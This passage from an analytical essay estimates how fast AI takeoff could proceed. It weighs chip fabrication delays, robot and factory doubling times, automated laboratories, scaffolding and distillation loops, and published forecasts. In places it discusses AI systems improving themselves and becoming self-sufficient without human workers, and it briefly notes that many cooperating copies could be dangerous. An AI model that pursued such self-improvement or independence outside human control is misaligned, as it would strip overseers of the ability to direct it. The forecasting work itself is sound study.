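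### Results that would count for each side

A company could test Davidson's claim by keeping some fields out of its research. Suppose it develops new learning methods on 15 fields and sets aside five others, including physical ones such as repairing engines and growing cells. It then measures how many hours of real practice each new generation of AI needs to match a competent professional in those five. If the number falls from 1,000 to 100 and then to 10, Davidson is right that a general way of learning can be developed in other fields. If it stays near 1,000 while scores in the first 15 fields rise sharply, Reed is right.

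People outside the company would have to judge the work by its results, such as whether the engine runs. The company would also have to keep data about the five fields out of each new generation's training. Otherwise the hours could fall simply because the AI had seen more examples.

Repeating METR's study with newer models would show whether the gap between passing tests and getting code accepted is growing. It should let the models revise their work after a maintainer's comments. If one round of comments closed most of the gap, the models would have lacked only feedback that is easy to give. A gap that widened over several generations of models, even with comments, would be much better evidence for Reed's view than the present study.

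Researchers could test this in robotics by having an AI build its own simulator for an unfamiliar task and train a policy network in it. They would then give the network zero, one or 100 hours of practice on a real robot and measure how often the robot succeeded. If one hour worked nearly as well as 100, and this held for many kinds of task, a shortage of physical experience would delay takeoff very little. If success kept rising steeply up to 100 hours, each new physical skill would need a lot of time on real machines.

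## How long do the loops through factories, robots and laboratories take?

An AI that has to learn from real machines needs somebody to build them, and the same is true of the chips it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and using robots to make more chips. For each, Forethought roughly estimates the delay, the chance that progress accelerates once AI does all the work, and how far computing could improve before it reached physical limits:

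| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ times |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In the past, doubling the resources for hardware research produced about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, while Forethought's central estimate for software is only 1.2 doublings. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that growth. Forethought expects the hardware figure to fall as chips approach physical limits, and its percentages don't account for regulation or war. But if the percentages are roughly right, progress could slow after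 a few months of better software, then accelerate again a year or two later when better chips arrive.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

In the mid-2010s, Google designed, built and installed its first AI chip, the TPU, in 15 months. The chip was simple by today's standards.

Suppose an AI company wants a new chip that an existing factory can make. Engineers usually spend a year or more describing the circuits, simulating them and arranging billions of transistors. The factory then makes masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and builds the chips on silicon discs in as many as 1,400 steps. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, this takes about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced chips. Packaging and testing take about six more, so the company can wait about 26 weeks for its first batch after the design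 is finished.

That batch often has faults. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got the design right first time. Nvidia had to change a mask for its Blackwell chips in 2024 because too few of the chips worked. Engineers also run samples hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to see whether they wear out early. Once the design is right, the company orders large numbers, waits up to 26 weeks again, and installs them. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its 100,000-chip Colossus data centre in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building.

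The table adds up these steps in round figures. The last column assumes an AI that designs chips almost instantly and makes no mistakes:

| Step | Human engineers | Perfect AI designer |
|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 12 months | A few days |
| First batch | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tests | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| Second batch, to fix faults | 6 months | None |
| Volume production | 6 months | 6 months |
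| Installation | 4 months | 4 months |
| Total | 36 months | 17.5 months |

The perfect designer halves the time. An AI company could also skip the trial batch and order the full production run immediately, cutting the total to about ten months. But if the design had a fault, the whole order might be useless. Factories can save a few more weeks by letting an urgent batch jump the queues between machines.

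Some improvements require equipment that existing factories don't have. To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker may need new lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, would have to build them, and the chipmaker would have to install them before it could make the first improved chip.

Building more factories takes longer still. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. At the average pace, plus 26 weeks to make the first chips, one pass through this loop takes about two years and four months. A company with a three-month software loop could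 complete nine passes in that time.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work in mines, factories and building sites, they could build more robots, which could build still more. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) calls this process an industrial explosion. It expects the process to begin with AI directing human workers, watching them through cameras and telling them what to do next. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold by doubling workers' productivity, tripling output through better management and doubling the number of people doing manual work. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that AI could bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best ones. The gain would also happen only once, and growth that feeds on itself would require robots to replace the human workers.

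The speed then depends on how long the robots take to double in number. American manufacturers have about two dollars' worth of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they add in a year. If they made only buildings and equipment, they would take about two years to double what they have. Forethought thinks factories run by AI would be productive enough to cut this to a year or less. It also estimates the doubling time from how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months, but building the extra factories quickly would cost more, so Forethought again estimates about a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

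Damon Binder, a physicist who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from official tables of what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. He then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and every industry's output went into expansion. For an economy with a single product, the calculation would be

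g = (1 − a)/k − d

where g is the growth rate, a is the share of output that the economy uses up as materials, k is the equipment it needs for each unit of yearly output, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Suppose a is 0.5, k is 0.75 and d is 0.07. Then g is about 0.6 a year, and output doubles in 14 months. If engineers halved the equipment needed, it would double in under seven.

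The full model has a version of this equation for every industry. In the technical series behind the article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds one realistic cost after another:

| Costs included so far | Doubling time with normal pauses for maintenance | Doubling time if machines never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
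| Harder mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output for people to consume | 26 months | 15 months |

The price of robots makes little difference. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, and so pays for itself in six weeks. That is optimistic for today's robots, most of which run only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. But when Binder assumes that both the robots and their computing cost ten times as much, the 11 months become only 18. Buildings, machinery and power stations matter more, because every industry needs them.

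The doubling times also assume an economy that already specialises in growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today but 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and moving from one to the other takes years. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and another two to double again. Even on Binder's figures, an industrial explosion using today's technology would start much too slowly to be a foom.

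Readers commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* also objected that the most advanced chips depend on a few very complicated machines with long delivery times, and that money may not be able to buy more of them quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small part of all the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could build extra capacity to make up for the delays. He accepted that his data might hide the bottleneck inside a larger industry. That is a real weakness, because a factory that lacks one essential machine can't make up for it with more of the others. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but did very little to establish how likely it was.

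### A billion research robots

In an online discussion of takeoff, one commenter argued that human records are too unreliable to train a superintelligence, which would need billions of robots to repeat all our experiments properly. Amazon had recently added 750,000 robots in two years, more than in all earlier years combined. The commenter calculated that if that growth continued, there would be a billion robots in 22 years, and described this as "takeoff but not foom."

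The arithmetic is about right. Going from 750,000 robots to a billion takes 10.4 doublings, which is about 21 years at two years each and ten at one year each. Amazon's fleet has since grown more slowly than the commenter expected. The company announced its millionth robot in July 2025, less than two years after reporting 750,000, so the fleet was doubling about every four years. Most of these robots move goods around warehouses and couldn't do a laboratory experiment.

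But the doubling time probably wouldn't stay the same. Products get cheaper as companies make more of them, and robots that take half as much work to build can double in half the time. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. The table shows how long it would take to get from 750,000 robots to a billion:

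| Growth rate doubles | First doubling takes two years | First doubling takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 21 years | 10 years |
| After every five doublings | 15 years | 7.6 years |
| After every three doublings | 11 years | 5.4 years |
| After every doubling | 4 years | 2 years |

The row for three doublings fits a common pattern in manufacturing. Todd suggests in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that costs fall about 20% each time production doubles, which halves them after roughly three doublings. Today's humanoid robots cost about $100,000, so at that rate a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price to about $11,000.

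A billion robots is also a strange target, because the world has roughly nine million full-time researchers, according to UNESCO, and only some of them do experiments. Ten million capable robots could do a great deal of laboratory work, and growing from 750,000 to ten million takes fewer than four doublings.

All these figures assume that the robots can do the work and that companies can make them in quantity. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production currently doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The main shortage for humanoids is precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately. Existing suppliers could provide enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times current production. Tesla is installing its first production line for its Optimus robot, but as of its second-quarter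 2026 results, it hadn't publicly confirmed that the line had finished any robots. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that everything on the robot is new and that no supply chain exists for it.

To double every few weeks, robots would also need a different energy supply. Today's large solar plants take about a year to produce as much energy as it took to build them, and an economy that runs on them can't double much faster than that. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs very thin panels that last one year instead of 25. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, they would produce as much energy as it took to build them in about ten days. Counting the factories and the time it takes to build them, the system could double in about 16 days.

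Most of the materials would spend very little of that time in processing. The longest steps, refining copper and nickel, take about a week each. Waiting a few days between steps would delay the work more than the processing itself, so good planning would matter a lot. But the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder also acknowledges that robots and chips have much longer supply chains, which may hold the economy back more.

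### When AI no longer needs human workers

Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a stricter test than the number of robots. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she asks when AI systems could survive and keep growing in number without any people. They would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair whatever broke. She thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years. He sees a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

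Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too, especially their hands and how often they break down. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which are small boxes on wheels. They seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

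His point about breakdowns matters for doubling times. If each robot can build one new robot a year and robots last ten years on average, their number doubles in about nine months. If they last two years, doubling takes nearly 17 months, and if they last only one year, their number doesn't grow.

Lee also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in 20 years would mean doubling about every 14 months, as in Binder's model. Lee's pessimism is therefore more about when robots will be good enough to start than about how fast factories could multiply.

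He also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If every worker in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this work, and that a more intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. But trial and error in a chip factory would be slow.

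A takeoff could begin before AI is completely self-sufficient. Lee agrees that AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them all. Binder similarly argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. However, a worker in Chile can't do the remaining task in a Taiwanese chip factory. Cotra guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to identify which jobs they do and track the number of people as it falls.

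### What automated laboratories have done

Laboratories have begun to combine AI with robots that carry out its experiments. In 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois reported a system that redesigns enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. In each round, which took about a week, an AI proposed changes and robots made and tested the new versions. After four rounds and fewer than 500 versions, one enzyme, used in animal feed, was 26 times as active as the original at neutral pH. People had to supply the starting enzyme and a way to measure improvement.

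In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment, in which GPT-5 used Ginkgo's automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make a protein without living cells. It tried 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40% from the best previous method. People still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedure. The experiment involved only one protein, so the recipe might not work as well for others.

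A materials laboratory at MIT used an AI system called CRESt to search for a better fuel-cell catalyst. In three months it explored more than 900 recipes and ran 3,500 tests, or nearly 40 a day. Its best catalyst delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. People still did most of the work of finding out why experiments failed.

OpenAI and Ginkgo tested more than 70 times as many candidates as the Illinois team but went through only two more rounds. Robots are therefore already good at running many tests at once. Both tasks were also close to ideal for automation, because each team had one number to improve and could measure it quickly. When results are harder to interpret, automation can produce mistakes faster. In 2023, A-Lab, a Berkeley laboratory, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, but outside chemists who checked the data concluded that none was new.

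### Delays that intelligence can shorten

A better planner could save much of the time that experimental work takes. Researchers at North Carolina State University showed this in 2025 with an automated laboratory that makes tiny crystals called quantum dots. Usually, the equipment mixes the ingredients and then waits up to an hour for the reaction to finish. The researchers instead kept the mixture flowing and changing, and measured it every half second. They collected at least ten times as much data in the same time, although the reactions were no faster.

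An AI could find many savings of this kind. It could notice that a planned trial would repeat an old one, order a replacement part before a machine broke, or use a furnace at night. These savings might be very large in a badly run laboratory and small in a well-run one.

Other delays come from the thing under study. Many human cells take about a day to divide. Engineers normally judge a concrete's strength after 28 days, because it goes on hardening for weeks. Medical trials have to wait for people's bodies to respond, however good the design being tested. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but the United States didn't authorise it until December. Volunteers needed two doses 28 days apart, and the regulator wanted at least two months of follow-up for half of them, so the trial would have taken about three months even with unlimited money and volunteers.

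Sometimes researchers can replace a slow test with a faster one. Chipmakers can't wait ten years to find out whether a chip lasts ten years, so they run it at a high temperature, where it ages faster. A standard formula gives the acceleration as

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both measured from absolute zero, E is the energy that sets off the damage, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. With a typical value of E (0.7 electronvolts), a chip ages 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C. The 1,000-hour test then represents about nine years of use.

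A superintelligence might invent many more shortcuts like this, but, as with a simulation, somebody has to check each one against the slow result it replaces. Testing a product with heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use and miss some that would, and a molecule in the blood that seems to predict a disease may not. An AI could often do this check with old records, but for a completely new kind of product or treatment it would have to wait for the slow result at least once.

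### Estimating one technology at a time

Because these delays differ so much, a single figure for how much AI would speed up "technology" means little. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) instead proposes choosing one technology, defining it exactly, stating what the AI can do and how much of it there is, and then estimating how long that AI would take to develop the technology. Epoch AI found only one public example, Binder's solar system, and thinks the field has spent far more effort on how capable AI might become than on how hard particular inventions are.

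The table gives a simple version of such an estimate. It assumes unlimited AI researchers at the level of top human experts and automated laboratories with no queues. The number of rounds is a guess in each case, and the total includes only the slowest test:

| Technology | Slowest test | Time per round | Rounds | Shortest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More active enzyme | Making and measuring new versions | 1 week | 4 | 4 weeks |
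| Stronger concrete | Hardening | 4 weeks | 3 | 12 weeks |
| Vaccine | Human trial | 3 months | 2 | 6 months |
| AI chip for an existing factory | Manufacture and packaging | 6 months | 2 | 1 year |
| Drug that makes mice live longer | A mouse's lifetime | 2.5 years | 2 | 5 years |

A six-month takeoff would leave time for the enzyme and the concrete, and perhaps for the vaccine. But the takeoff could end before the first new chips reached a data centre, so the AI would have only the chips it already had. A smarter AI might need fewer rounds, which is why Epoch AI suggests starting with AI at the level of human experts. If a billion such AIs could develop something in two years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

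People have made good estimates of this kind before. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel. Epoch AI, which gives this example, admits that it chose its successful examples with hindsight. And Tsiolkovsky showed only that space travel was possible, which is easier than predicting how long it would take.

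The number of rounds is the hardest part to estimate. For chips, researchers could count the extra batches each past project needed and check which faults a better simulation would have caught. For ageing, they could look for a measurement in young mice that predicts how long the mice live. If such a measurement worked, each later round might take months instead of years, but the first test of a new kind of drug would still have to run until the mice died.

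## What would a bootstrapping sequence look like, stage by stage?

Nobody has yet carried an improvement from better scaffolding through to better chips without people doing much of the work. The sequence below is therefore hypothetical, not a forecast or a description of any company's plans. It starts with an AI company that has agents that can carry out research projects on their own and a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

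| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Checker | Cycle time | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | A fixed model and tasks with tests | Agents that solve more tasks for the same money | Test suites | Hours per rewrite, about two weeks per search | The fixed model's limits, or scaffolding that suits only the benchmark |
| 2. Distillation | Runs that passed the tests | A smaller network that does the same work more cheaply | Test suites and unfamiliar tasks | Weeks to two months | Bad examples, or a network too small to learn the skill |
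| 3. Small experiments | Cheaper agents, and chips for testing their ideas | A better training recipe | Scores of small trial models | Days to weeks | Too few chips, or gains that vanish at scale |
| 4. New base model | The best recipe and a large share of the chips | A more capable model, which goes back to stage 1 | Benchmarks and real research | About three months | A failed run, or better scores without better research |
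| 5. Chips, robots and laboratories | The new model's designs and instructions | Faster chips and new measurements | Working chips and physical tests | A week for some laboratory tests, about two years for chips | Manufacturing time and a shortage of factories |

Researchers have shown the first two stages working together on a small scale. Companies routinely run small experiments and train new base models, increasingly with AI's help. OpenAI reports that it uses agents to help train and evaluate its future models. AI has also directed automated laboratories, but only on narrow tasks and with people handling materials or solving problems.

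### What scaffolding and distillation have achieved

Scaffolding tends to improve most when it starts out poor. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, where one agent that rewrote its own code went from 17% to 53%. A better agent went from 45.3% to 57.3% after another system repaired its scaffolding, and an agent that started at 70.6% and built its own tools as it worked reached only 75.4%. These agents differed in other ways too, but a company with good scaffolding probably shouldn't expect to gain another 30 points by improving it.

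The new scaffolding may also fit the tools and conventions of one benchmark too closely, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to a second programming benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks there, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

Tests take up much of the time in this stage. To save time, Zhang and colleagues gave each new agent ten tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and another 140 only if it ranked among the best. An AI that could judge a rewrite by reading it would save more time. But *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that inspecting the code doesn't establish how well the agent will perform.

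Distillation can use results that a search for better scaffolding would discard. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) built 65 versions of the scaffolding around one model from parts of four existing agents. The best version solved only 4% more programming tasks than the standard one. All 65 together solved up to 58% more, because different versions succeeded on different tasks. Some of that gain was probably luck, since 65 versions had 65 sets of attempts.

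A company can't get most of that 58% by choosing one version, and it doesn't know in advance which version will suit which task. But once tests have identified the successful runs, it can train a network on all of them. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a similar system, which tries other scaffolding from a fixed set when its usual scaffolding fails, and trains a single network on the behaviour that succeeded.

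As in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025), the smaller network learns to reproduce the larger agent's reasoning and actions, but not the results its tools returned. It will get those from the tools when it works on its own. This training can make a small model worse at problems it could already solve by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the company needs to test the model's old skills as well as its new ones.

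*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alternated the two stages on models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. A language model reviewed the failed runs, attributed the failures to part of the scaffolding and proposed a repair. The system kept the repair only if it reduced that kind of failure without worsening performance on other tasks. The researchers then trained each model on its own successful runs and repeated both stages.

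On three mathematics competitions, the models averaged 54.2% with human-designed scaffolding and 58.5% with repaired scaffolding alone. One round of further repairs and training raised the average to 73.5%, and a second round raised it to 78.9%. Most of the improvement came after training began, which supports putting distillation straight after the search for scaffolding.

The Co-Harness paper describes these gains as compounding, but the first round added 15 points and the second only 5.4. The first round removed 36% of the models' errors, and the second removed 20% of those that remained. On the easiest competition, the smaller model improved only from 84.0% to 84.7% in the second round. Chen and colleagues think it was approaching the limit of its reasoning ability.

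They give three conditions for the loop to keep going. Better scaffolding has to produce better training examples, the network has to learn the skill instead of depending on the scaffolding, and the stronger network then has to make further changes to the scaffolding worthwhile. They also found that some repairs fixed one fault but caused another, and that too many repairs at once could overwhelm a weak model.

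*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) lists other systems that alternate the two stages. *CoTrace* (2026) compared ways of choosing the training runs and found that training the network helped in one case but not in another. Even a run that passes its test can be a bad example, because the agent may have repeated the same steps without making progress or found a leaked answer.

### Eight times the attempts

If three rounds of distillation each halve the cost of an attempt, the company can make eight times as many attempts for the same money. It won't get eight times as much research, because attempts are only part of the cost of testing an idea, and the agents' ideas overlap.

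If the agents originally account for a share *s* of the cost of testing an idea, then by Amdahl's law the number of ideas the company can test rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (s/8 + 1 − s)

If agents became eight times cheaper and accounted for half of the cost of testing an idea, the company could test 1.78 times as many ideas on the same budget. The multiple would be 4.7 if agents accounted for 90% of the cost, and only 1.1 if they accounted for 10%. If the company divided its computing power between agents and experiments as AI 2027 forecasts, it could test only 12–24% more ideas.

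Extra attempts at the same problem help even less. A small network that succeeds on 20% of attempts already solves 89% of its tasks within ten independent attempts, so 80 attempts could solve at most 12% more tasks.

The agents' ideas may also overlap, since copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert points out that a researcher can benefit a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. An AI manager might remove the human limit, but it would still have to find 300 different tasks worth doing.

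The growth equation represents this overlap with λ, the exponent on research effort. If λ is 0.8, testing 1.78 times as many ideas makes research about 1.6 times as fast. Suppose better methods normally make training three times as efficient each year, or about 10% more efficient each month. The research speedup would raise that monthly gain to about 16%.

That is a modest result for an eightfold saving. But if the agents already made research ten times as fast, a month's work would make training about 2.5 times as efficient, or 4.3 times with the cheaper agents. The agents' starting ability therefore matters more than whether distillation makes them eight times cheaper.

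The company also has to choose a recipe that works for the next base model. Lambert expects agents to be good at improving one number, such as a small model's error, but much worse at making many improvements work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty in a model's later training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging its other abilities. If he is right, hundreds of successful small experiments might still leave the hardest part of the work undone.

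He also doubts that companies will let AI spend billions of dollars on experiments without people deciding which projects get the money. A month's wait for approval would add a month to the development of every new base model. Faster agents wouldn't shorten that wait, though managers might approve projects sooner once they trusted the agents' results.

### A calendar for one pass

The calendar below gives each stage a length. Each search for better scaffolding takes two weeks, and the gain halves each time, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. After four searches, the agents solve 1.42 times as many tasks for the same money. Unlimited searches would raise this only to about 1.46, so the company stops after four. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a few revisions could be enough to raise the level at which extra computing power stopped helping.

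| Stage | Assumption | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Four two-week searches | 2 months | 1.42 times as many solved tasks for the same money |
| Distillation | Three two-month rounds, each halving the cost of an attempt | 6 months | 11 times as many |
| Small experiments | Four weekly batches | 1 month | A training recipe 16% more efficient |
| New base model | One training run | 3 months | A better model to start the next pass |
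| Chips | One generation | 24 months | More computing power |
| Total | | 36 months | |

Chips take up two-thirds of the sequence's time. Without them, the sequence takes a year, and distillation accounts for half of that. Finding better scaffolding is the quickest way to get a visible improvement, but cutting that stage from two months to a day would shorten the full sequence, including chips, by less than 6%.

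These figures are illustrative. The two years for chips is between the estimates for human engineers and for a perfect AI designer using an existing factory. The company could start designing chips before it finished the new model, or improve the scaffolding during distillation. But distillation might not produce a network eight times cheaper and equally good at research.

The bigger uncertainty is where physical processes will delay the sequence. The next table compares three cases. In the last column, the digital stages are four times as fast, with each scaffolding search taking three days, each distillation two weeks, the small experiments a week, and the training run a month.

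| Where the sequence needs new chips | Total with the original digital stages | Total with faster digital stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 year | 3 months |
| Only at the end | 3 years | 2 years 3 months |
| At all five stages | 11 years | 10 years 3 months |

Only the first case could produce a foom. A company that needs no new chips can finish a pass in three months and begin another with a better model. If it needs one new generation of chips at the end, making the digital work four times as fast saves only a quarter of the total time. If every stage has to wait for new chips, the same speedup saves 7%.

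The case with chips only at the end is faster than it looks, because the company can keep working while a factory makes the chips. At three months a pass, it could complete eight more digital passes in those two years. If those passes produced a vastly more capable AI, takeoff could be over before the chips arrived, and the chips would matter mainly for what the AI did next. They would delay takeoff only if the AI couldn't get far beyond human ability without them.

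It seems unlikely that every stage would need new chips. That would require, for example, that each improved network run well only on hardware made for it. More plausibly, each improvement would need a physical test, because the company wants an AI that can work in laboratories and can't trust its simulators. Suppose the four scaffolding searches, the three distillations, the set of small experiments and the new model each needed a four-week laboratory test. The nine tests would add about eight months, so a pass that had taken a year would take 20 months. One-week tests would add only about two months.

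### Training a successor takes months

The sequence is slow partly because the company has to train each new network. In Yudkowsky's original picture, an AI would read its own source code, find the flaws and rewrite itself. Around the time of GPT-4, people debated online whether this idea still made sense for deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

The person who opened the debate thought that the argument for rapid self-improvement mostly didn't apply to neural networks. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a network, and they don't divide neatly into parts that an AI could inspect and replace. An AI could help train a better successor, but each successor would take months and a lot of money. Several generations would therefore take well over ten months even in an aggressive scenario, and going from human level to far beyond it would probably take years or decades.

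One commenter suggested that AI might learn to predict the effect of changing a network's weights, much as AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins, and could then add a new skill directly. The sceptic replied that working out which weights to change requires the same computation as training, or something equivalent. Nobody has shown a general way around this. If somebody did, distillation and the new base model might take days instead of nine months, which would eliminate most of the time needed for the digital stages.

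Another participant compared the numbers in a network to compiled code, which machines run and people rarely edit. On this view, the source code is everything people write: the network's design, the programs that collect data and run the training, and the scaffolding. AI can rewrite all of that. This seems right, and AI companies now use AI for much of this work. But the delay remains because the company still has to run the new training program to get a better network.

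A third participant calculated that a company might need to train several thousand trial models, at more than $2 million each, to find a good design for a general AI. Three thousand would cost at least $6 billion, which the participant took as a reason foom couldn't happen. Anthropic spent more than that on computing in the first half of 2026, so the total no longer looks impossible. The objection about time holds up better, because frontier training runs still take months.

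The best reply in the debate was that takeoff might not require a new network. An AI could write faster code, use less memory or run a network with less precise numbers. These gains would eventually run out, but enough of them together could look like an explosion while they lasted. Some participants added that an AI might be very dangerous without being far beyond human level, if it could run many copies that worked well together.

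In the constructed calendar, scaffolding and distillation make the agents 11 times as productive for the same money after eight months, before the company trains any new base model. With the faster digital stages, this takes under two months. That would be an enormous change for a company with a million AI researchers. But it would give the company more work of roughly the same quality, and Tadepalli's model implies that tasks the agents still couldn't do would limit the benefit.

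In Forethought's simulation, the explosion takes more than three times as long if AI systems have to be retrained. If software has to double 4.3 times before progress becomes twice as fast, the explosion takes eight months without retraining and 27 months with it. If software has to double only 1.5 times, it takes 1.3 months without retraining and 4.6 months with it. Forethought's retraining estimates leave out improvements to finished models, and it thinks large improvements of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff without training from scratch.

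The objection from deep learning is therefore strong against an AI that rewrites itself into a superintelligence overnight, but weaker against a takeoff of several months, in which the company makes quick improvements to the current model while training the next. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such improvements could go. In the Co-Harness experiment, the second round added about a third as many points as the first. If gains in research ability shrink as quickly, the company will soon need a new base model, and the takeoff can't continue until that model is trained.

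## How long do forecasters expect takeoff to last, and what do they assume about experiments?

Published forecasts of takeoff range from less than a week to never. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about experiments, and some arises because forecasters define the start and end of takeoff differently.

### Forecasts from growth models

Tom Davidson published an early detailed model of takeoff in 2023. It estimates the time from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years. In the model, companies keep buying chips, and AI helps improve both chips and software. Davidson guessed that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks.

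Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. His model originally put human-level AI at about 2040, but with newer data it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). An earlier start tends to mean a shorter takeoff in his model, so the 2.9-year figure is probably out of date too.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress better software alone could bring in a year once AI has taken over all AI research, assuming the number of chips stays fixed. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress at the recent rate, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. They put the chances of fitting the same amounts into four months at about 40% and 10%.

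Davidson and Houlden's scenario starts with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher. The systems are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this would make software progress between two and 32 times as fast, with a median of eight. They assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so a year at the median pace would bring four years' worth, passing the three-year mark even without further acceleration. Ten years' worth in one year would require software progress to average 20 times its usual pace, and software would need to have that much room to improve. They guess that it could improve by six to 16 years' worth before reaching its limits, and this is the input they are least sure of.

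The estimate of the jump relies partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Asked how much faster AI progress would be with 900 times as much labour, they gave answers from two to 20 times, with an average of five. When they estimated the gains from different sources separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average rose to 14. An overall speed-up of five means software progress about ten times as fast, so each doubling of labour would speed up software research by about 26%. Ho and Whitfill got the same figure from OpenAI's budget. The average of 14 implies about 40%. The survey can't settle which figure is closer, because it had only five respondents and their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

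The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, measures takeoff from an earlier point, when an "automated coder" can replace all of a company's programmers, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its model, once AI does all the coding, the main shortage is chips for experiments, so progress depends largely on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, but in 38% of the simulations each doubling would take less time than the last.

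In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a 30% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of getting there in under three years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview published in August, he gave a median of two years.

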